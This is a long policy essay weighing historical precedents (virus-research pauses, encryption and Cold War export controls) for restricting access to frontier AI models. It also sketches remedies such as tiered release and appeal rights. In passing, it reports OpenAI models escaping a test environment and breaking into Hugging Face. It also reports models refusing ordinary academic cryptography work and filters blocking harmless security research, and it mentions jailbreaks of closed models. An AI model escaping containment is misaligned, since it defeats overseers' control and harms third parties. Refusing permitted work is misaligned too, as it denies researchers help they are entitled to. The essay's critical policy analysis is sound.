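| Who first decides whether a project is covered | The funding agency | The funding agency | The researcher and institution, then the funding agency |
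| Who reviews covered projects | The head of the agency, for exemptions | A committee at HHS | One review body for the whole government |
| Privately funded research | Asked to stop | Not covered | Not banned, but institutions with federal life-science money must report it |

Purely computational research remains legal in most cases, even if it designs new biological agents. The government would need further legal authority, probably from Congress, to ban privately funded work.

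NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. But an NIH notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the projects flagged in 2025 will stay on hold until the agency has working rules, which were due on November 17. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a page for its researchers with entries up to November 16, still told them to watch for guidance. By then, some projects had been waiting more than a year for a decision on whether they were dangerous.

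### Did the research stop or move?

The pause interrupted some federally funded work. If NIH exempted ten of the 21 projects, eleven remained on hold. Only two frozen projects came back for review in 2018. The leaders of the others may have dropped the disputed experiments, changed them so that they needed no review, or found other money. Each of these would mean something different for containment, and the number of reviews is not enough to tell which happened.

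Shea warned in November 2014 that researchers might leave the field or that the work might move to countries with fewer rules. No one tracked whether either happened. The pause applied to some foreign laboratories, because NIH also funds research abroad, but it had no effect on laboratories funded entirely by their own governments. No one counted how many privately funded researchers agreed to stop.

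Some of this information may exist in future, because the 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to report every year any potentially dangerous research that other funders pay for. Outsiders may see little of it, because agencies will treat the reports as confidential business information where appropriate. A company that takes no federal money doesn't have to report anything.

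Experience with human embryonic stem cells suggests that other funders can replace federal money. President George W. Bush limited federal funding for that research in 2001. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* found no decline in the American share of publications afterward, and notes that state funding exceeded NIH's in some recent years. The comparison is loose, because stem cells promised treatments that state governments and patients' groups wanted to support, whereas a state has little reason to pay for a more transmissible influenza virus.

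After the attacks of 2001, the United States also tightened security rules for laboratories that held certain dangerous agents. Complying with such rules can make research less productive. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues of how many research papers each million dollars of funding produced.

| Organism | Papers before 2002 | Papers after 2002 | Change in cost per paper |
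|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times as high |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times as high |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times as high |

Costs rose for the unregulated bacterium too, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Relative to that bacterium, a paper became about 3.7 times as expensive for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The study did not separate the cost of security from other changes, such as a shift to more expensive experiments. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola still rose sharply because the government spent much more on research into them. The 2014 pause withdrew money instead, so its effect on output was probably worse for the few laboratories it reached.

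### Did it prevent any harm?

The absence of an outbreak during the pause doesn't show whether the pause worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the eleven projects left on hold would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of starting a pandemic. Their combined chance over three years would have been about 0.33%, so there would almost certainly have been no pandemic even without the pause. But if a pandemic would have killed ten million people, stopping the projects would have saved 33,000 lives on average. If each project's risk had been one in a million a year, stopping them would have saved 330 on average.

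The disagreement about the pause was therefore largely about a probability that nobody could observe. At a meeting in 2015, after Lipsitch presented his calculations, Fouchier said he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers", according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. His doubts about the estimates were reasonable, but anyone who decides to fund the research is also assuming that the risk is low enough, even without giving a figure.

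The pause also did little to test the claim that spreading a capability increases deliberate misuse. In 2012 people worried that a terrorist might copy the ferret experiments, but by 2014 officials were mainly worried about accidents. A laboratory accident can happen even if few people know how to do the work. Pausing experiments can reduce that risk, but everything already published remains available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

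### Did a few laboratories gain?

There is no count of the laboratories doing this research before and after the pause, so nobody can show that the field became more concentrated. It was small to begin with. *Gain-of-function research* (Schmidt, 2021) reports that the first two projects to go through the 2017 review belonged to Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose work had started the dispute. They were therefore the first to get approval under the new rules, which looks like an advantage for incumbents, although the pause had also set them back. There is no sign that the committee turned a newcomer away, but it received too few proposals for anyone to compare its treatment of newcomers and incumbents.

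The 2026 policy could favour large universities more clearly. Any institution that receives federal life-science money must set up a review panel of at least five qualified people without conflicts of interest, appoint an official contact and train its researchers every year. A large medical school probably has the necessary experts already, while a small college may have to recruit them from elsewhere. As with the testing of AI models, a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small organisation's budget. The government has published no estimate of that cost, and the rules are too new for there to be data on whether small institutions are leaving the field.

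Penalties could add to the effect, because an institution that breaks the rules may lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science money for up to five years. A cautious university might therefore avoid a harmless project whose status is unclear. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease, according to the report 虎嗅网 carried. She had been more positive about the 2024 version, though she said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

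### What virologists say the research is for

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, argues that the ferret experiments showed that H5N1 can spread through the air among mammals, and that no other experiment could have shown this. He argues that people could then take the threat seriously before the virus changed on its own. Ralph Baric, who pioneered similar work on coronaviruses, says it helped him identify dangerous strains and test drugs against them. Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID until 2022, said in 2012 that the benefits of the ferret work "far outweigh the risk".

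Critics doubt that the research can provide this kind of warning. Simon Wain-Hobson of the Pasteur Institute says nobody can predict the next pandemic, which removes the main reason for doing the work. Jesse Bloom, who studies viral evolution, points out that nothing researchers in Wuhan had learned helped stop COVID-19. When Schmidt asked scientists for important discoveries from gain-of-function research, they struggled to name many. That is evidence against large practical benefits so far, although very few laboratories had done such work and part of it had been paused for three years.

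Casadevall and two colleagues also argued in 2014 that basic knowledge deserves weight even if its uses are unknown. This is true of science in general, but it is a weak argument for an experiment that endangers outsiders, because anyone can assume unknown benefits large enough to justify any risk. Epstein raises a similar concern about the advisory board's 2016 recommendations, which required the benefits to justify the risks but did not require the benefits to be specific or likely.

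Lipsitch and two co-authors, Nicholas Evans and Meira Levinson, drew on the ethics of medical trials. Volunteers in a trial can learn about the risks and refuse to take part, but an escaped virus could infect people who had never heard of the laboratory. They proposed applying a principle from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments written after the Second World War, that a risky study should produce valuable results no other method could provide. Virologists disliked the association with Nazi medicine. But Casadevall's claim about the ferret experiments, if correct, is the kind of evidence this principle requires, so the two sides disagree less about the standard than about how many experiments meet it.

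Even critics of the research do not support every restriction. Lipsitch supported the 2025 order only cautiously, and he said the 2026 policy might be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the broad categories will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM represents many scientists who depend on this funding, but Lipsitch's similar complaint about vague wording is harder to attribute to self-interest.

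### Scientists or officials?

The New Atlantis argues that virologists lost the debate by treating it as a technical matter for experts, when it was a political question about what risks the public should bear. This argument has some support, since researchers ended their own moratorium, the advisory board consisted of experts, and Congress did not order a review of the policy until ten years after the ferret papers.

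But the scientists on these panels had less power than this suggests. The advisory board could only make recommendations, and the committee at HHS could review only what an agency sent it. Staff at the agency that wanted to fund a project made the most important decision, which was whether the rules applied to it. Many of them were scientists from the same field, and they had good reason to believe in the research because their job was to support it. Vague definitions also gave them a great deal of discretion.

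NIAID's funding of bat coronavirus research in Wuhan is the best-known example. The 2014 announcement referred to "SARS viruses". NIAID says this meant the virus that causes SARS in people, which would leave out the related bat viruses studied in Wuhan. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University molecular biologist and fierce critic of the research, says it meant the whole family of SARS-like viruses. The wording allows both readings, but NIAID's counted because it controlled the grant, which continued throughout the pause.

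NIH had required the researchers to stop and report back if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Documents published by The Intercept showed that some modified viruses did so in mice, but NIH concluded that the restrictions still did not apply, and there is no sign that the work stopped. By contrast, in 2018 a Pentagon research agency apparently rejected a proposal from the same nonprofit that had passed the NIH money to Wuhan, partly because the work might count as gain-of-function research. The Pentagon had no review framework of its own, so the pause still applied to it. This is only one case, but it suggests that the outcome depended heavily on which agency interpreted the rules.

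Senator Rand Paul accused Fauci in 2021 of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it, but they were using different definitions. Paul meant any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant work that NIH had decided required special review. Epstein thinks the policy entitled NIH to make that judgement. If so, the fault lay partly in the policy, which let a funding agency make this decision about its own grant without an outside check.

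The 2025 suspensions raised the same problem under an administration that wanted stricter rules. Ebright accuses NIH's virology staff of having "simply nullified" the president's order by not reporting projects in their own field. That would explain why so few viruses appeared on the list. Staff in other fields may also have read a broad definition literally and reported harmless work. Either way, the people who ran the grants largely determined which research stopped.

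The 2026 policy is meant to limit this discretion. Researchers must state in writing whether their work is covered, and the new review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers. The body will include specialists in ethics, law enforcement and national security as well as biology. It must provide its members' names and report publicly each year on its recommendations, which partly addresses Casadevall's complaint that the earlier reviews were held in private.

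Officials nevertheless keep a great deal of power. The funding agencies set up the review body, so its independence depends on whom they appoint. The White House has the final say over how every agency carries out the policy. Officials also largely decide which projects carry a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, and are banned, and which "could potentially" lead to one, and are permitted. The policy gives researchers no right to appeal if their project is banned.

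## Do the encryption and virus-research cases carry over to frontier AI?

A precedent is useful only if the earlier technology resembled the new one in the ways that determined how the restriction turned out. Strong encryption, enhanced viruses and frontier models are all dual-use, but governments face a rather different problem in containing each.

| | Strong encryption, 1990s | Enhanced viruses, 2014 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
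|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of first creation | A programmer's time | A research grant and a secure laboratory | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars |
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Nothing for published methods, but skilled work for the virus itself | Almost nothing for weights, though the largest models need expensive computers |
| Independent suppliers | At least 167 strong products outside the US | Few; the pause letters went to at least 14 institutions | A few companies at the frontier, with open-weight developers months behind |
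| Is use mainly protective? | Yes | The knowledge may protect people; the virus does not | It depends on the user |
| Worst plausible harm | Criminals and hostile states communicate unread | A pandemic | Widespread cyberattacks, or expert help in causing a pandemic |
| What the restriction acts on | Exports | Federal funding | Chips and access to hosted models |
| Can anyone see misuse? | Rarely, since the purpose is to hide messages | An outbreak is visible, but its origin may not be | The host often can; nobody may see it on a downloaded model |

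### Making a model and copying one

Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP himself and released it through a couple of friends. As Zimmermann (2021) recalls in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, volunteer engineers then came forward, and about 15 months later they published a much stronger version in ten languages. The US government could not stop people like these from producing encryption, because they needed little more than skill and a computer, whereas no group of volunteers could train Mythos.

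Governments can therefore try to prevent rivals from making a frontier model at all. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours export controls, wants governments to concentrate on chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models. So far, such efforts have achieved less than the cost of training might suggest. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models, partly because developers can make their algorithms more efficient.

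Once a developer publishes the weights, a model is much more like PGP. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that export rules generally exempt software in the public domain. Officials also struggle to detect files crossing a border, and may need digital forensics to prove that it happened. The main difference is that anyone with a home computer could run PGP, while few people can run the largest open-weight models without a hosting company.

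The developer of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone, which nobody could have done to PGP or to a virus that had left the laboratory. Anthropic did this with Fable and Mythos on the day the government's order arrived.

### Protection and attack

In *Why I Wrote PGP*, Zimmermann (1991) compared encryption to an envelope. If most people sent postcards, anyone who used an envelope would look suspicious, so each person's privacy is safer when everyone uses envelopes. Wide use of frontier models also has shared benefits, because when one user fixes a software flaw, the fix can protect everyone who installs it. But another user may look for flaws to exploit. Encryption can help criminals hide their messages, but a model can help them commit the crime itself.

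Governments lost access to some messages when the encryption controls were relaxed in 2000, but the change did not give anyone a new way to attack a hospital. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every frontier model were free to download.

Virus research is a closer match to frontier AI than encryption is in the size of the harm, and both put many people at risk without their consent. But the pause mainly addressed accidents, while most access restrictions on AI are meant to prevent deliberate misuse. AI's nearest equivalent to a laboratory escape came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A list of approved customers would not have prevented this, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing.

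The gain-of-function pause also worked by withholding federal grants, which private AI companies don't need. Cutting federal research funding would mainly hurt universities, which already have far less computing power than the companies. But for years, the agency that wanted to fund a virus project also decided whether the rules covered it. Similarly, AI developers now make many of the judgements about whether their own models are safe to release.

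### Which precedents people remember

Encryption may be a popular precedent partly because so many people know that the government backed down. Lewis, for example, describes six failures of American export policy but only one success, the control of designs for military jet engine parts. His examples may be sound, but we cannot estimate how often controls fail from a collection of striking failures.

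Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 40 restrictions failed. If historians wrote about 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes, a reader would find 8 failures and 3 successes. Restrictions would appear to fail 73% of the time, although the true rate was 25%.

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, makes this objection about technological restraint in general. The weapons that states abandoned get much less attention than those they built. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though many need further study.

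These cases weaken the claim that powerful technologies always spread, but they don't help much in judging access restrictions. In most of them, the people who could have built something decided not to, whereas a rule about Mythos has to keep an existing model from people who want it. Some technologies on the list may also have failed because they didn't work well enough. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well.

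Maas himself doubts that AI will be easy to restrain. Restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies earn money from each new model, and several of them compete.

Selection can also make controls look better than they were, because successful smuggling may stay secret. A Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviets machines for making submarine propellers. Investigators discovered the sales only after American analysts noticed in 1987 that the propellers on Soviet submarines were unexpectedly advanced. If the propellers had been less advanced, the export rules might have looked effective.

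A fairer test would use cases that resemble today's restrictions, whether or not they are famous. The Cold War embargo resembles the chip controls because it was also meant to slow a rival power. The 2013 controls on hacking software resemble the limits on models' cyber abilities.

### CoCom

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies agreed on lists of technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. They did so through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that met in Paris. Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they also describe frequent evasion.

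Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, think the success of CoCom, the West's Cold War export-control regime, depends on the goal it is judged by. CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from threatening NATO for four decades. It may have helped the West keep its lead in military technology, but estimates of that lead varied widely.

| Estimate | Western lead | Role of export controls |
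|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, head of the Pentagon's export control effort, 1978 | 2 to 5 years in electronics | Contributed to the lead |
| Pentagon, on the mid-1970s | 10 to 12 years in microelectronics | Not separated from other causes |
| Pentagon, on the mid-1980s | 4 to 6 years in microelectronics | Soviet acquisition had cut the lead |
| CIA, 1986 | 8 to 9 years in semiconductors | "Possibly" a factor |

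Mountain ran the programme, so he had a reason to think well of it. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports the CIA's figure and the agency's view that poor Soviet production and management were more to blame. The Pentagon and the CIA may have measured different things, but with estimates of the lead in the mid-1980s ranging from four to nine years, nobody could say with much confidence how many of those years the controls had added. The Hoover Institution also reports that studies looking for a significant effect did not find substantial evidence of one.

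The Soviet Union got hold of a great deal of Western technology and often wasted it. In a 1975 survey, 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal Western technology. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be trying to get the same IBM computer.

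CoCom is weak evidence for chip controls because the Soviet Union would probably have trailed the West even if it could have bought Western technology freely. Chinese developers, by contrast, make good use of the chips they have, and their open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

CoCom worked best in the 1960s, when the allies kept to a narrow list of militarily important goods. In the 1970s, member governments asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and in the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Some companies ignored the rules. Toshiba agreed to sell the Soviets its machines after learning that French firms were selling them similar ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* points out that the two blocs traded little with each other, which gave CoCom an advantage that today's controls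 lack.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is looser. Its 42 members keep a common control list, but each decides for itself which exports to license. In 2013 they added entries on "intrusion software", which police and spies use to break into phones and computers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, the entries covered the systems that command and deliver such software and the technology for developing it.

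Israel adopted the controls that year and EU members followed at the start of 2015, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*. American officials published a draft rule in May 2015 and expected it to affect only a handful of spyware products. But Wiggin's *United States to renegotiate controls on intrusion software* explains that Americans would usually have needed a licence to share this kind of know-how with a foreigner. Someone who finds a flaw often has to write a small attack to prove it exists, so the draft could have stopped an American from showing a foreign colleague how to fix a product.

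Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the government that the wording of the Wassenaar proposal was too broad and would directly affect his research. Cisco and Symantec also objected, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal*. Both companies sold security products abroad and would have had to apply for licences, but academics and rights groups with no such sales made similar complaints. More than 100 members of Congress asked the White House to intervene.

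Much of the trouble came from the American draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that Britain's version of the controls did not affect the reporting of flaws, while the US rule might (EFF 2015). The members renegotiated the controls in 2017, and the United States issued its rule in October 2021, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Intrusion Preclusion* (2021). The objections show how the draft would have hindered defenders, but they are not evidence about whether the controls kept spyware from repressive governments.

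Anthropic's filters create the same difficulty when they block harmless security work to catch attacks. But the company can adjust a filter in days, while the American government took eight years to turn the 2013 agreement into a rule. An open-weight model took only five months to match Mythos 5 on cyberattacks. A government that regulates each dangerous ability through the normal process will usually be too late, which is one reason officials turn to faster, less accountable tools such as Lutnick's letter.

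### What separates success from failure

Controls have worked best when the excluded buyer could neither make an equivalent nor find another seller. Lewis writes that after the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own and became a competitor. Merton reports that American satellite makers' share of the world's commercial market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, after export controls introduced in 1999 had strengthened European rivals. The 1995 figure predates the controls by four years, so other causes may explain part of the fall.

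Controls also work better when what they cover is hard to pass on. A Pentagon panel argued in 1976 that the United States should worry less about finished products and more about the knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. Jet engines support this view, because a country can buy an engine and still not know how to make its parts. But know-how is a vague category, and CoCom's lists grew partly because officials took the panel's advice.

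By these standards, the machines that make advanced chips are a good target because few companies sell them and buyers cannot easily copy them. Just Security argues that controls on this equipment still impose real costs and delays on China, although they can no longer decide who leads in AI. A hosted model is a good target until somebody else offers an equivalent, while published weights are a poor target from the day they are released. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints.

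### "Such controls never work"

In June 2026, while Mythos was offline, TechCrunch's *From PGP to Mythos* compared the order with the encryption controls. The argument that history shows such controls never work depends on four steps.

1. PGP spread around the world despite the export rules, so the rules failed.
2. A model is also software, so Mythos or something like it will spread too.
3. The government gave up its restriction within three weeks, which shows that such restrictions cannot last.
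4. Governments should therefore stop trying to restrict access.

The first step is only partly right, since the rules probably did delay encryption in ordinary software, which was what intelligence officials mainly wanted.

The second step's conclusion is plausible, but the reasoning behind it is wrong. PGP spread because people copied it, whereas there is no public sign that anyone has copied Mythos. Instead, Moonshot built a model that performed about as well on AISI's tests of cyberattacks. Building an equivalent model takes chips, money and possibly distillation, and governments can limit all three. The encryption case is therefore no basis for predicting how long an advantage like Anthropic's will last. Direct measurements of how long other developers take to catch up are better evidence, and they suggest a lag of months.

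On the third step, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of the official reason for the order, since Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. But the order cut off every customer for two weeks and most of them until June 30. It ended because the government withdrew it in exchange for commitments from Anthropic, not because users got around it. Anthropic's own, narrower restrictions on Mythos were still in force in November.

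The last step doesn't follow even if the others are right. A restriction that is certain to fail in six months could be worthwhile, but only if defenders can repair enough in that time, as browser makers can, and the burden on everyone else isn't too high.

### "AI is too dangerous for any precedent to apply"

Virus research could lead to an engineered pandemic that kills millions of people, which is also among the worst harms people fear from AI misuse. Supporters of restriction therefore can't dismiss all of this history by arguing that earlier technologies could not do as much damage. If someone thinks AI could cause human extinction, the comparison understates the stakes, but it is still of some use.

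Greater danger makes each month of delay more valuable without making a restriction better at causing delay. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people and a restriction lowers its chance by one percentage point. The restriction saves 10,000 lives on average, and would save a million if the harm were a hundred times as large. But if criminals can download an equivalent model, the restriction may not lower the chance at all, in which case it saves no lives however large the harm. Precedents are useful for estimating how much a restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe, even when they are a poor guide to the size of the harm.

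Anyone who rejects the encryption case because AI is unprecedented also loses some of their own evidence, since they cannot then rely on CoCom or the abandoned nuclear programmes. They could still use evidence about AI itself, such as tests of whether novices do better with a model, but that evidence has to support the particular restriction they want.

AI differs from the earlier cases in two important ways. One model can write software, find flaws and answer questions about viruses, so a rule aimed at one danger may block many unrelated uses. AI also advances much faster. The West measured its lead over the Soviet Union in years and would hardly have counted a delay of a few months as a success, but a few months may be the most that a restriction on AI can achieve.

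### Which lessons carry over

The most popular lesson of the encryption case, that nobody can contain software, applies to published weights but not to models that stay on a company's servers. The case's reassuring outcome doesn't carry over either, because encryption could not be used on its own to attack anyone. The main legal argument is also hard to apply to AI, because the courts that protected source code were dealing with text that programmers write and read, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that no one can read in that way.

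The funding pause offers no usable method for controlling private companies. CoCom is a better model for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but its results probably make such controls look more effective than they are, because the Soviet Union was bad at using the technology it obtained.

The lessons about how officials behave carry over better, because they don't depend on how the technology works. In all three cases, officials used vague terms and then decided what they meant, and harmless users suffered as a result. Exemptions also went to organisations that the government or a company already trusted. Banks got strong encryption in the 1990s, and more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos in June 2026 while the public waited for Fable.

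Encryption and access to AI research became directly linked in December 2026. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) recounts that on December 2 the NSA called for an immediate move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, because AI companies had discovered undisclosed weaknesses in systems now in use. The Financial Times then reported that the NSA had asked the companies to pause this research, except for a few people working in partnership with the agency. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would restrict access to their findings, withhold their methods and add safeguards to their models.

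Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate. But he says models have begun to refuse ordinary academic work that they would have helped with a few weeks earlier, and he fears that the NSA could achieve the control over independent research that it has sought for half a century. The agency failed to get that control by law in the 1970s. Academic cryptographers now depend partly on models that a few companies host, so an agreement with those companies could give the agency some of that control without a vote in Congress.

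The 1990s are an imperfect guide to this dispute too. Officials then wanted to keep strong encryption from foreigners, whereas now they want people to replace encryption that has become weak. Replacing it will take time, and publishing an attack before that work is finished could expose a great many people, so the case for secrecy is stronger than the case for the 40-bit limit was. It weakens once people have replaced the vulnerable systems, or once an open-weight model can find the same flaws.

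## Can access be restricted without concentrating power?

How long a restriction should last depends on how long defenders need to put protections in place and on what people without access lose while they wait. Browser makers can ship a security fix within weeks, while a new vaccine may take a year or more to reach most people.

### A break-even test

Another month of restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. It prevents less as defenders finish their repairs, and the harm it causes tends to grow because the few organisations with access keep gaining customers, skill and influence. A scheme that admits most honest applicants causes less of this harm than one with 50 partners.

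The figures below are invented for illustration. The biological case uses the earlier example, in which AI added 400 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use, those deaths amount to a loss of about $333 million a month.

| | Software flaw | Biological threat |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented in month 1 | $100 million | $333 million |
| Month 2 | $40 million | $333 million |
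| Month 3 | $10 million | $333 million |
| Each later month | Nothing | $333 million |
| Cost of exclusive access | $10 million in month 1, rising by $10 million a month | The same |
| Last month in which the restriction is worthwhile | Month 2 | Month 33 |
| The same, if exclusive access costs half as much | Month 2 | Month 66 |

In month 3, the restriction on the software flaw prevents $10 million of harm and costs $30 million, so it should already have ended. Over six months it would cost $210 million and prevent $150 million of harm. The biological restriction prevents more harm than it costs for almost three years, but only if nobody publishes an equivalent open-weight model. If someone publishes one after six months, the restriction prevents no further harm but still costs money.

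Admitting more honest users halves the loss shown in the last row. This doubles the time for which the biological restriction is worthwhile but doesn't change it for the software restriction. The end date therefore matters most for software, while a long biological restriction is much easier to justify if more legitimate researchers can get access.

Nobody has measured the cost of exclusive access, so it is the weakest number here. If it started at $100 million and rose by another $100 million every month, the biological restriction would be worthwhile for only three months. Money is also a poor measure of political power. Someone who thinks exclusive access could help a small group seize a government would add a small chance of an enormous loss, which might outweigh the restriction's benefits from the first day.

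### Exempting small developers

An exemption for small developers reduces the disadvantage they face from fixed compliance costs. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that never became law, included a statement that new requirements should not bar new entrants. It is harder to decide which developers count as small.

One option is to base restrictions on computing power. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials can check computing power fairly easily, but it is an imperfect guide to danger, since Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less computing power.

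Another option is to set the threshold by revenue, as a House draft from June 2026 did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's frontier AI law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai would have counted as small in 2025, yet its GLM-5.3 later produced working attacks on Firefox. A revenue threshold protects newcomers, but it also means some of them may release dangerous models without full testing.

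A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem but requires testing every model. A cheap screening test would reduce the expense. In the earlier example, full compliance cost a developer with $100 million in revenue 20% of that revenue. A $100,000 screening test would cost it 0.1%, and only developers whose models did alarmingly well would need the full evaluation. A public institute could offer the screening for free.

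### The same tests for open and closed models

A ban on open weights gives an advantage to companies that sell closed models, however safe the banned models are. Testing both open and closed models removes that automatic advantage. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whose text is on congress.wiki, covers both because it defines deployment to include releasing an open-source system.

Özcan and colleagues worry about the opposite imbalance, in which regulators examine closed models rigorously but give equally capable open-weight ones little scrutiny. Their example is from 2025, when Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published, with few constraints, an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common test existed to compare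 the two models' danger.

The same test could give different verdicts on two models with the same dangerous ability, because a fair tester examines each model in the form an attacker would use. A closed model would be tested with its safeguards and account checks in place, while an open-weight model would have to be safe even with its safeguards removed. Open-weight developers would reasonably complain that this amounts to a ban on the most capable open-weight models. But harmless open-weight models would pass, and closed models with weak safeguards would fail. The jailbreaks that Far.ai found suggest that some developers' closed models might fail.

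### Limits on the gatekeeper

Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal limit the discretion of a company or agency that decides who may use a model. A small bank that the gatekeeper turns away can find out which requirements it didn't meet, and outsiders can check whether similar applicants get similar answers. But dishonest applicants can use the criteria to tailor false applications. The gatekeeper could reduce this risk by publishing the criteria while keeping its methods of detecting fraud secret.

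Appeals also have to be quick. Officials had 120 days to decide on exports under the old Commerce Control List. If open-weight models catch up in six months, a 120-day decision uses up two-thirds of the period in which access is valuable. An appeal that takes a year would not help a company waiting for one model, though it might improve the rules for the next.

Expiry dates address a different problem, officials' reluctance to give up a power. The gain-of-function pause was supposed to last less than a year and lasted more than three. If it had expired automatically, officials would have had to argue for each extension. But an expiry date can arrive before defenders are ready, and officials may renew restrictions out of habit. One answer is to end a restriction on a fixed date or when a comparable open-weight model appears, whichever comes first, unless officials publish new reasons for keeping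 it.

Developers can set an end date for restricted access by giving defenders a model early and then publishing it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. However, slow-moving defenders such as hospitals gain little from a short delay. Developers could rotate early-access places or reserve some for small organisations so that the same partners don't always come first. They would also have to pay for repairs, because Project Glasswing found flaws in open-source software much faster than volunteers could fix them.

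### Tiered release and outside researchers

Özcan and colleagues propose matching a model's openness to the evidence that it is safe. Most models could remain open to everyone. A model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way. For other work, researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with a model without holding its weights.

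Outside researchers need access because otherwise only the developer, and perhaps the government, knows what a model can do. Giving them the weights is risky, since one leak has the same effect as publication. If 50 laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Having researchers study the model in a sandbox reduces this risk, but whoever runs the sandbox can watch them and cut off critics. A university or public institute would therefore be a better host than the developer whose model is under study.

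Sceptics doubt that anyone can safely release a dangerous capability in the open, and Özcan and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this view. They describe methods for making weights resist tampering, encrypting parameters and erasing dangerous knowledge, but consider them all early-stage. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might never be safe enough for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them. For those models, tiered release would be a permanent restriction and would concentrate power in the way it was meant to avoid.

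Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might keep more models in the open tier. This is more promising for biology than for cyberattacks, because few users need advanced virology from a general model, whereas a model may learn how to carry out cyberattacks from ordinary programming material.

### Public computers and DNA orders

Rules about access don't help a university that can't afford the hardware. Publicly funded computing addresses that barrier directly, but frontier training is so expensive that public money would pay for few runs. A government spending $500 million a year could fund one $1 billion training run every two years, or 250 projects a year that each adapt an open-weight model for $2 million. The second option would help many more newcomers, provided there are still good open-weight models to adapt. Officials or a committee would have to choose the projects,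 which would make them gatekeepers too, so they would need published criteria as much as a company does.

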